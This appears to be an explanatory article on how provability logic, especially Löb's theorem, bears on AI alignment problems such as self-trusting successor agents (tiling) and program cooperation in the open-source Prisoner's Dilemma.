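# Mathematical logic in AI alignment research

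## Provability, self-reference and Löb's theorem

AI alignment research looks for ways to make artificial agents do what their designers intend. One strand of it uses tools from mathematical logic, the mathematical study of proof, truth and computation. Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Researchers in this area treat an agent as a program that has to reason about programs, including its own code and that of any successor it builds or other agents it meets.

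A program is a finite text, and running it means following mechanical steps. The claim that a given program outputs 7 on a given input can therefore be translated into a claim about whole numbers, so an agent that predicts what a program will do is reasoning about statements of arithmetic. This needs no advanced machinery. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that anyone can already give a theorem-prover its own source code and ask for proofs about it.

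This leads to four problems. An agent that builds a new version of itself needs grounds for trusting the new version's reasoning. Two programs that can read each other's code must each predict a choice that depends on the other's prediction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) traces the surprising cooperation that can result to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. An agent that chooses by proving things about its own actions has difficulty reasoning about the actions it will not take. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses what such an agent should do when someone shows it a proof that it will take a particular action. Finally, no agent can prove everything it needs, so it must have a way to assign degrees of belief to arithmetical statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

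The theorems behind these problems mostly date from between 1931 and 1955, and they concern what a formal system can prove about itself.

### Arithmetic that describes proofs and programs

A formal system consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A machine must be able to check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules.

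The standard system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its language has a symbol for zero, a mark ′ for "the next number after", and signs for addition and multiplication, so that 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2. In the presentation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives, PA has seven basic axioms. Three of them describe counting: zero comes after no number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor. The other four fix the two operations:

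x + 0 = x, x + y′ = (x + y)′, x × 0 = 0, x × y′ = (x × y) + x.

PA adds induction to these axioms. For every formula φ(x) of the language, if φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. A proof that 2 + 1 = 3 takes two steps, from 0″ + 0′ to (0″ + 0)′ and then to 0‴.

Nothing in this language refers to formulas or proofs. Kurt Gödel solved this problem in 1931 by giving each formula a number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be encoded as the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. Any numbering scheme works as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

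An algorithm can check whether the number n codes a PA proof of the sentence with code m, and PA can settle every question of this kind about particular numbers. So there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) such that PA proves Prf(n, m) when n codes such a proof and proves the negation when it does not. The code of φ is written ⌜φ⌝, and □φ abbreviates the sentence "there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)".

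"PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, is a statement we make about PA from outside, whereas □φ is a sentence in PA's own language about the existence of a certain number. □φ is true exactly when PA ⊢ φ, because any number that satisfies the condition in □φ is the code of an actual proof of φ. But PA may or may not prove □φ, as with any other sentence. In particular, PA's failure to prove φ does not imply that PA proves ¬□φ. As shown below, if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□φ for any φ.

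The same coding works for programs. Whether program M halts with output S after exactly t steps can also be checked mechanically, as *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, notes for Turing machines. Suppose M halts with output S after exactly 4,012 steps. Then PA proves that it does, and from this proves the weaker statement that M halts with output S after some number of steps. The proof is in effect a transcript of the computation. Such a proof exists however many steps M takes to halt, so every true statement of the form "M halts with output S" is a theorem of PA.

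Statements that a program never halts behave differently. For each t, PA proves that M has not halted by step t, but no finite transcript covers every t. Sometimes a general argument does, as when induction shows that a program that keeps adding 1 to a counter never halts. But no formal system that proves only truths can prove this for every program that never halts. If one could, we could decide whether any given program halts by running it while listing the system's theorems, until either the program halts or the theorem that it never halts appears. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such general method exists, and Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to nearly every question about what programs compute.

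The gap appears even in school algebra. A program can search for an integer solution to a polynomial equation by trying all the integers. If a solution exists, PA proves that it does. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some equations have no integer solutions even though PA cannot prove that they have none. Another example is a program that checks all PA proofs in order and halts if it finds one ending in 0 = 1.

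### Self-reference, and three facts about □

Coding lets arithmetic talk about sentences. The diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer, in effect, to its own code. For every formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The construction resembles a program that prints its own source code. Let sub(k, n) be the code of the formula that results when one takes the formula with code k and puts the numeral for n in place of its variable. This is a computable operation, so PA can express it. Now consider the formula A(sub(x, x)), and let f be its code. Put f in place of x, and call the resulting sentence D:

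D is A(sub(f, f)).

By the definition of sub, the code of D is sub(f, f), so D applies A to its own code. PA can compute this code and therefore proves the equivalence.

The lemma shows that D is provably equivalent in truth value to the sentence stating that D has the property A. It does not show that the two sentences mean the same thing. People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has A, which is a useful picture but goes further than the lemma. The proofs below need only the equivalence.

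They also need three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Internal necessitation: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because a proof of φ has a code, and PA can check that code. Distribution holds because joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adding χ as the last line gives a proof of χ, and PA can prove this fact. Internal necessitation is more laborious to prove because it requires carrying out the argument for necessitation inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages in a textbook.

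Necessitation applies only to statements that have already been proved. It does not yield the implication φ → □φ, which would mean that whatever is true is provable.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel had applied the diagonal lemma to unprovability to get a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent PA does not prove G. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H is provable. Intuition gives little help, since the equivalence seems compatible with either answer. Georg Kreisel pointed out the next year that the answer depends on how one expresses provability in arithmetic.

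Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) showed that, for the ordinary provability predicate □, a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb derived this from a more general result, and credited its general form to the paper's referee, who was Henkin.

Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question, because PA proves □H → H and therefore proves H. The proof of the theorem starts with any sentence φ for which PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.

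1. PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. PA ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by distribution.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by distribution again.
6. PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, by internal necessitation.
7. PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. PA ⊢ □φ → φ, which is the hypothesis of the theorem.
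9. PA ⊢ □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. PA ⊢ ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. PA ⊢ □ψ, from line 10 by necessitation.
12. PA ⊢ φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The first seven lines hold for any φ and show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The hypothesis is used only at line 8, to get from "φ is provable" to "φ". PA has then derived the conditional equivalent to ψ, so it has proved ψ, and φ follows.

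Löb observed that the same trick produces a paradox in ordinary language, known as Curry's paradox. It uses a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The same argument would prove any other claim. The paradox does not arise in PA because PA has no formula that means "is true". PA does have a formula for "is provable", but with that substitution the argument needs line 8 as an extra premise. The result is a theorem about when that premise is available.

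By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, and then the conditional is trivial, since a provable statement follows from anything. This is surprising because nearly all mathematicians believe that everything PA proves is true, so one would expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, as a routine statement of its own reliability.

Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic (PA), and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA also cannot prove the conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds", even though the conditional is true because Goodstein's theorem is true.

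The proof can also be carried out inside PA, which gives PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ. This formula is the characteristic axiom of GL, the modal logic of provability. nLab's *Löb's theorem* explains that to show a proposition is provable, it is enough to prove it on the assumption that it is provable. This makes the theorem a tool for proofs as well as a limit on them, and the work on cooperating programs uses it as a tool.

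The □ above ranges over proofs of every length, and no actual program can search them all, which raises doubts about applying these results to real software. Critch therefore proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, in which "provable" means "provable within a stated length", from four assumptions about how efficiently the proof system can handle its own proofs. One was that the system can verify a proof of length ℓ by a further proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that gives a polynomial bound, and shows that this weaker bound suffices. Löb's theorem therefore does not depend on unlimited computing power, though the bounded version guarantees its conclusion only once the length limit is large enough.

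### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a refutable sentence such as 0 = 1. Because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove ⊥. The arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥ therefore expresses that PA is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥. Then PA also proves □⊥ → ⊥, by propositional logic. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ, so PA proves ⊥ and is therefore inconsistent. The same argument applies to any formal system that extends PA.

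Gödel's 1931 argument predates Löb's theorem and takes a different route. The proof that a consistent PA does not prove G is elementary enough to formalise within PA, so PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, if PA proved its own consistency it would also prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and many people find this argument easier to believe than the twelve-line proof. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and let PA + ¬φ be PA with ¬φ added as an axiom. Then PA + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, which states that PA does not prove φ. PA also proves that if φ is not provable in PA, then PA + ¬φ is consistent. PA + ¬φ therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

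If PA is consistent, the program that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 runs forever, and PA cannot prove that it does. A consistent PA also cannot prove of any sentence, however absurd, that it has no proof in PA. A proof of ⊥ would yield a proof of any φ, so PA proves □⊥ → □φ. If PA proved ¬□φ for even one sentence φ, it would therefore prove ¬□⊥, which states its own consistency, and a consistent PA cannot prove that.

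Expressing provability in another way avoids some of these problems. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser introduced a modified predicate under which φ counts as provable if it has a proof and no proof with a smaller code proves ¬φ. If PA is consistent, this predicate holds for exactly the same sentences as □, yet PA proves the corresponding statement of consistency. Because there is a known proof of ¬⊥, a proof of ⊥ would count only if its code were no larger than that proof's, and PA can check those finitely many candidates. However, Rosser's predicate does not satisfy all three derivability conditions. An agent that used it could prove this form of consistency, but could not in general reason about its own proofs by the steps that make □ useful.

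### Soundness, belief in soundness, and proof of soundness

Discussions of Löb's theorem often confuse three claims. The first is that PA is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. The second is that we believe PA is sound. The third is that PA proves its own soundness, which is false if PA is consistent.

PA cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence, because Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. The closest substitute is the reflection principle, the scheme □φ → φ with one instance for each sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ.

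A system can prove its own soundness without being sound, and a consistent system can prove that it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including every instance of its own reflection principle, so a system's proof of its own reliability would be worthless as evidence. For the second case, add □⊥ to PA as an axiom. Since PA does not prove ¬□⊥, the new system is consistent. It is also unsound, because the added axiom means that a PA proof of 0 = 1 exists, and none does. The system proves that some number codes such a proof, but it also proves of each particular number that it does not code one. It proves its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in any extension of PA.

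None of this gives us a reason to doubt PA. The second incompleteness theorem concerns what PA can derive, and mathematicians can use principles outside PA to argue that it is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 using an induction principle stronger than any PA has. Gödel concluded in a 1951 lecture that whoever perceives with certainty that some axioms are correct has "a mathematical insight not derivable from his axioms".

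We can add that insight to PA as axioms, taking every instance of □φ → φ, where □ still means provability in PA. The resulting system is sound if PA is, and it proves that PA is consistent. But its own soundness is a further claim, about provability in the larger system, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too. However many times we repeat the step, we never get a system that proves its own soundness. If □ instead refers to provability in the system that contains these axioms, then by Löb's theorem that system proves every sentence.

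The difficulty extends beyond formal arithmetic to any agent whose beliefs satisfy the three derivability conditions. *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives a counterintuitive example. Suppose that my mathematical beliefs could in principle be listed mechanically, that they are consistent with PA, and that I count as believing everything PA can derive from them. The formula for "follows from my beliefs" then satisfies the derivability conditions. By Löb's theorem, I can believe that 1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from my beliefs only if it does follow from them.

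*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In these logics □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". The systems S4 and S5, usual for knowledge, include □φ → φ as an axiom, since nobody can know a falsehood. KD45, usual for belief, has the weaker axiom ¬□⊥, which says that the agent does not believe a contradiction and implies □⊥ → ⊥. All three systems also satisfy the three conditions, so Löb's theorem makes each of them inconsistent if self-referential sentences are added. Without such sentences the logics are consistent, and they may do no harm for agents that never reason about their own reasoning. But an agent that does arithmetic and can read its own code gets self-reference from the diagonal lemma, whether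 or not its designers want it. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Giving an agent the axioms of PA does not give it the designer's confidence that PA is sound. People who believe that PA is sound infer "this action is safe" from "there is a proof that this action is safe" without noticing the inference. An agent whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of PA can make that inference for a sentence it has already proved, but it cannot adopt a general rule that covers proofs it has not yet seen. It would need such a rule to approve a successor that will act on proofs of its own. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle.

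## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

Most formal models of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is part of that world and must also reason about itself. An agent that can rewrite its own code or build another agent faces an acute form of this problem, because the future then depends on a program it chooses now.

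Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) describes an agent with a goal G and a formal system T. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action leads to G. Building a successor is an action, so it needs such a proof too. If an agent can always approve a successor that follows the same rule, the design can repeat for any number of generations. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) compares this to a tile that repeats across a plane, the source of the word "tiling".

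The parent can work out everything the successor will do and check each action only if the successor is no cleverer than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the parent's proof to rely on general facts about the successor, such as that it acts only on proofs. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to portray minds greater than one's own.

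### Why the parent cannot approve the child

Suppose a program controls a dam and is about to hand over to a child program. The goal G is that the reservoir does not overflow. Leaving the gates open is safe, and the parent can prove this. Closing them saves water but might cause a flood, so the child closes them only if it finds a proof in T that closing them will not lead to an overflow. Let c be the statement that the child closes the gates. To approve the child, the parent has to prove c → G. The natural argument has three lines:

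1. c → □(c → G), which the parent proves by reading the child's code.
2. □(c → G) → (c → G), since what T proves is true.
3. c → G, from lines 1 and 2.

Line 2 is an instance of the reflection principle for T, and the parent also reasons in T. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 only if T already proves c → G, so the parent can use the argument only when it does not need it. For example, if the parent knows that the coming weeks will be dry, it can prove c → G from that, but then it has solved the child's problem itself.

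Suppose that in heavy rain the parent can prove that closing the gates would cause a flood, so T proves c → ¬G. Then c → G holds exactly when the child leaves the gates open, and the child leaves them open exactly when T has no proof of c → G. So T proves that c → G is equivalent to its own unprovability, which makes it a Gödel sentence for T. If T is consistent, it does not prove this sentence, and the child will leave the gates open. Anyone who believes that T is consistent can see this, but the parent cannot prove it, even though both parent and child can prove that closing the gates would cause a flood.

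Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that AI designs defined only on finite sets avoid the technical problems of infinite sets, and that finite sets are adequate for a finite universe. In the dam example, we could limit the child to proofs of at most a million lines. T can then prove that the search fails, because the search is finite. But that proof gets longer as the limit rises, so a parent that wants to build a child with much more time to think than the parent has would still lack a usable argument.

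Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-improving program of this general type, the Gödel machine, in 2003, though no one has fully implemented it. It runs an initial problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs, using axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. It rewrites itself only once it has proved that switching to the new code now has higher expected reward than continuing to search. That comparison accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber argued that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal given its axioms. He accepted that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove.

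Because of the Löbian obstacle, those ignored improvements probably include many of the most important ones. The machine can approve new code that provably makes the same choices with less wasted computation. But other new code might have its own proof search and later rewrite itself in ways the present code cannot foresee. Those rewrites will be good if the proofs behind them are sound, which is the assumption the dam's parent could not justify.

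### Giving each generation a weaker system

The parent can approve the child if the parent uses a stronger system than the child does. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA together with every instance of the reflection principle for PA. If the child uses T₀ and the parent uses T₁, line 2 of the argument is an axiom of the parent's system. The parent therefore proves c → G. In the heavy-rain case, it combines this with c → ¬G to prove that the child will not close the gates.

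The child cannot repeat this, because it uses PA and so cannot approve a grandchild that also uses PA. To allow for a grandchild, the parent has to start with T₂, which adds the reflection principle for T₁. The child then uses T₁ and the grandchild uses PA. The parent does not need to know whether the child will adjust the gates or build the grandchild, since in either case the child acts on a T₁ proof, and T₂ includes the axiom that T₁ proofs are sound. The chain ends with the grandchild because it uses PA and cannot approve a successor that does too.

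An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred handovers in a row. If it instead starts with the union of all the systems Tₙ, it can approve a child that uses any Tₙ, but only n further handovers remain once it has picked n. Each generation also loses some theorems that its parent could prove, even though the process is meant to produce more capable agents. In 2013, Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician at MIRI, constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Consistency is enough for goals like the dam's, because an overflow at any particular moment would be provable in PA and would contradict a proof that none occurs. So the chain need not end, though no theory in the sequence can prove the one before it consistent.

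### Parametric polymorphism

Another of Fallenstein's ideas, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. This system, T_κ, extends PA with a constant κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. Its extra axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Löb's theorem does not apply because each axiom's conclusion differs slightly from the sentence T_κ proves.

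T_κ is sound for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms add nothing, so everything T_κ proves is true. When κ is 1, the new axioms mean only that the theorems are true when κ is 0, which was just shown, so every theorem is again true. The same reasoning extends this to 2, 3 and so on.

In the dam example, an agent in charge on day t acts only when T_κ proves that the reservoir will be safe through day t + κ. Its child takes over on day t + 1 and needs a proof that the reservoir will be safe through day t + 1 + κ. The parent reads the child's code, sees that the child will have such a proof, and applies the new axiom. This lowers κ by one, so the parent concludes that the reservoir will be safe through day t + 1 + (κ − 1) = t + κ, which is what it had to prove. If κ is 0, the parent only has to check day t, which it can do directly. The child can approve a grandchild in the same way,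 and so on indefinitely.

Since the theorems hold for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside that the reservoir never overflows. No agent can conclude this itself, since each proves safety only up to a day that depends on κ. The method therefore suits goals that we can divide into finite stretches of time. It also gives an agent less trust in its contemporaries than in its successors. If an agent knows only that a second machine, searching for T_κ proofs on day t, will find a proof of safety through day t + κ, the agent can infer safety only through day t + κ − 1, one day short of its own standard. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that some proof-based agents do tile when they can prove certain basic properties of their environment, and shows that they can do so for causal graphs with a particular structure.

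Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related method in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, which is considerably stronger than PA. They built a model of higher-order logic inside HOL4, meaning a collection of sets in which the logic's statements are true or false. Anything provable in the logic is true in the model. They then showed how to make a statement φ mean the same inside the model as outside it, which yields "if φ is provable, then φ".

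The construction assumes that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. For repeated self-replacement, Fallenstein and Kumar needed an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, and they called that version model polymorphism. Their work shows that a machine can check this kind of trust argument in full detail, but the argument rests on assumptions that the logic itself cannot justify, as Löb's theorem leads one to expect.

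### Systems that vouch for themselves, and the procrastination paradox

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver added a predicate for "assertible" to PA. He argued that the resulting system in effect verifies its own soundness, provided its arithmetical theorems are true. A parent that uses this system can conclude, without moving to a stronger one, that whatever its child proves is assertible.

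The drawback is that "assertible" has to mean something weaker than "true". Suppose a system proved, for every φ, that if φ is assertible then φ, and also proved each of its own theorems assertible. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were assertible, then L would hold, so L would not be assertible. Therefore L is not assertible. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L and therefore also proves that L is assertible, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. A consistent system of Weaver's type therefore cannot turn "it is assertible that the dam is safe" into "the dam is safe" as a general rule.

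Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, shows how an agent can go wrong if it treats assertibility as good enough to act on. The agent has to make sure that someone presses a button, and it doesn't matter when. Each day it either presses the button or leaves the job to its successor, and it leaves the job only if it can prove that someone will press the button later. Suppose that it trusts every proof in its own system. On Monday it reasons that on Tuesday its successor will either press the button or wait. If the successor waits, it will have proved that someone will press the button after Tuesday, and Monday's agent trusts that proof. Monday's agent concludes that someone will press the button after Monday in either case, so it waits. Tuesday's agent and every later one reason in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

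Löb's theorem rules out the trust that Monday's agent relies on, but weakening that trust until the system is consistent may not remove the paradox. The same reasoning works with "assertible" in place of "true" if the system allows the step from "it is assertible that φ is assertible" to "φ is assertible". The claim that someone will eventually press the button is consistent with any finite number of days without a press, so a consistent system could allow the delay forever.

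Parametric polymorphism keeps an agent from putting off the button press forever. To wait on Monday, the agent would have to prove that someone will press the button within κ days, where κ might be 0. Waiting fails when κ is 0, so the agent can't prove this and presses the button. In a 2014 paper on self-improving agents, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, warned that a naive design either lets the agent put off an important task forever or stops it from approving even obviously safe rewrites.

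### What Löb-safe logics give up

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach tries to remove the obstacle by changing the logic of knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem requires internal necessitation, □φ → □□φ. For belief, this is positive introspection, the principle that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach drops it for both knowledge and belief. He also drops negative introspection, the principle that an agent that does not know something knows that it doesn't, because it implies positive introspection in these logics.

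He keeps the principles that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief and that beliefs are consistent. One of his two logics adds that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it does not know φ. The other requires only that such an agent not know that it does not know φ. He proves that Löb's theorem does not follow for belief by giving an example, with two possible situations, in which the theorem's premise holds and its conclusion fails.

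Giving up introspection is reasonable for people, who often don't know what they believe. It is less suited to an agent that can read its own source code, because such an agent can check a proof it has found and so prove that it has found one. An agent without introspection would also find it harder to reason about successors that share its design, but the paper's logics don't include successors or actions, so they can't be used to test this.

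A more serious problem is that the account of knowledge in both of Ahrenbach's logics becomes inconsistent once we add a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know this sentence", even though the logics block the contradiction that comes from Löb's theorem. The paper's motivation is that agents can consider self-referential sentences, and its introduction observes that such sentences seem to make the truth principle inconsistent. Montague's argument confirms this if we read "known" for "assertible". The argument uses neither kind of introspection, only the principle that knowledge is true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and both logics keep these. Their account of belief escapes this argument because it has no principle that beliefs are true.

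### From proofs to probabilities

In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares explained why they kept studying agents that rely on proofs, even though they doubted that real agents would act on formal proofs alone. They argued that the usual alternative, a standard expected-utility maximiser, violates the Vingean principle because it evaluates a plan by calculating what happens at each step, including each choice by its future self. Proofs were the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms. On this view, the Löbian obstacle is a test case, and a solution within formal logic would be useful mainly for what it suggested about other kinds of reasoning.

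In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. He promised a paper in a footnote, "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but MIRI also announced in the update that it would no longer share its research by default. The paper does not appear to have been published. In 2025, Demski and colleagues still described Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that reason logically.

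Without the paper, it is hard to know what the claim amounts to, because small differences in the problem statement matter a great deal. For example, the LessWrong post *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* considers a chain of agents, each of which answers a mathematical question and designs its successor. The questions get harder, so no agent can solve them all in advance. The post gives a solution that arguably meets every stated requirement, yet describes it as cheating. In the discussion that followed, its author suggested that a better version of the problem would require self-improvement, not just self-copying.

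*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) gets a basic form of tiling by having agents prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor notes that the idea is more than a decade old. The dam example shows why this might help. If the child closes the gates, a transcript of its computation proves that it does, so □c holds. The child closes them only if □(c → G) holds, and the distribution rule then gives □G. The parent can therefore prove, without a reflection principle, that if the child closes the gates, a proof of safety exists.

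The step from □G to G still needs a justification, which here is the designers' belief that T is sound. In this simple version, each generation also adds another box, so a grandparent that applies the same reasoning to the parent gets only □□G. If T is sound, □□G also implies G, but the agents' rule would have to accept □□G.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gave up proofs as the basis for action. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong did not turn it into a tiling theorem. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in.

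Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation, leaving no later decision for it to trust.

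A more realistic agent chooses each response separately, when the need arises, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and it would have done better to rewrite itself in advance to press green. A second theorem shows that this kind of agent tiles if such situations never arise, but Demski and colleagues call that a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and replace it with narrower ones. One is roughly that the agent expects at least as good a result from whatever response a joint optimisation would select as from any particular response it could fix now. This assumption is closer to the Vingean principle, since the agent relies on the process without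 predicting its output.

Demski and colleagues present these results as sketches and expect that much more work is needed before the results yield practical advice. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption about joint optimisation so that the agent's expectations may be off by a small amount. The error doesn't grow in the course of the argument, so the agent may still expect to benefit from modifying itself, but by no more than that amount. Full tiling requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the available self-modifications together. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved statements, have their own form of self-trust.

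Some recent engineering work avoids the question by keeping part of the system fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent built around an AI model that never changes. The agent may alter only the surrounding software and a small component that steers the model, and each change must pass a statistical test that keeps the risk of error within a limit set in advance. The test can only select among things the fixed model can already do, so it never has to approve a new version of itself or a successor that reasons better than anything seen before.

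## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to approve its successor, but it also allows two programs to cooperate in a game where standard game theory predicts that both will defect. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players A and B each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Critch uses in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

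| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

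In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Two copies of DefectBot, which ignores its input and defects, are still in equilibrium, but other equilibria now exist because one program's choice can depend on the other's code.

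CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot then defects, so the pair is a program equilibrium. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program of this kind before Tennenholtz did.

CliqueBot is fragile because it only compares text. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, and so do a CliqueBot in C++ and one in Python. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A CliqueBot could carry a list of other acceptable programs, but then people have to do all the reasoning in advance. A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result,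 but if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. No real program can finish searching all PA proofs, so they treated an agent as an arithmetical formula about its opponent's code. The agent cooperates if the formula is true of that code and defects if it is false.

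FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. If PA is sound, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and everything a sound system proves is true.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, both programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This outcome is harder to see because each program seems to need the other to move first, which suggests that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in a version of this case, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

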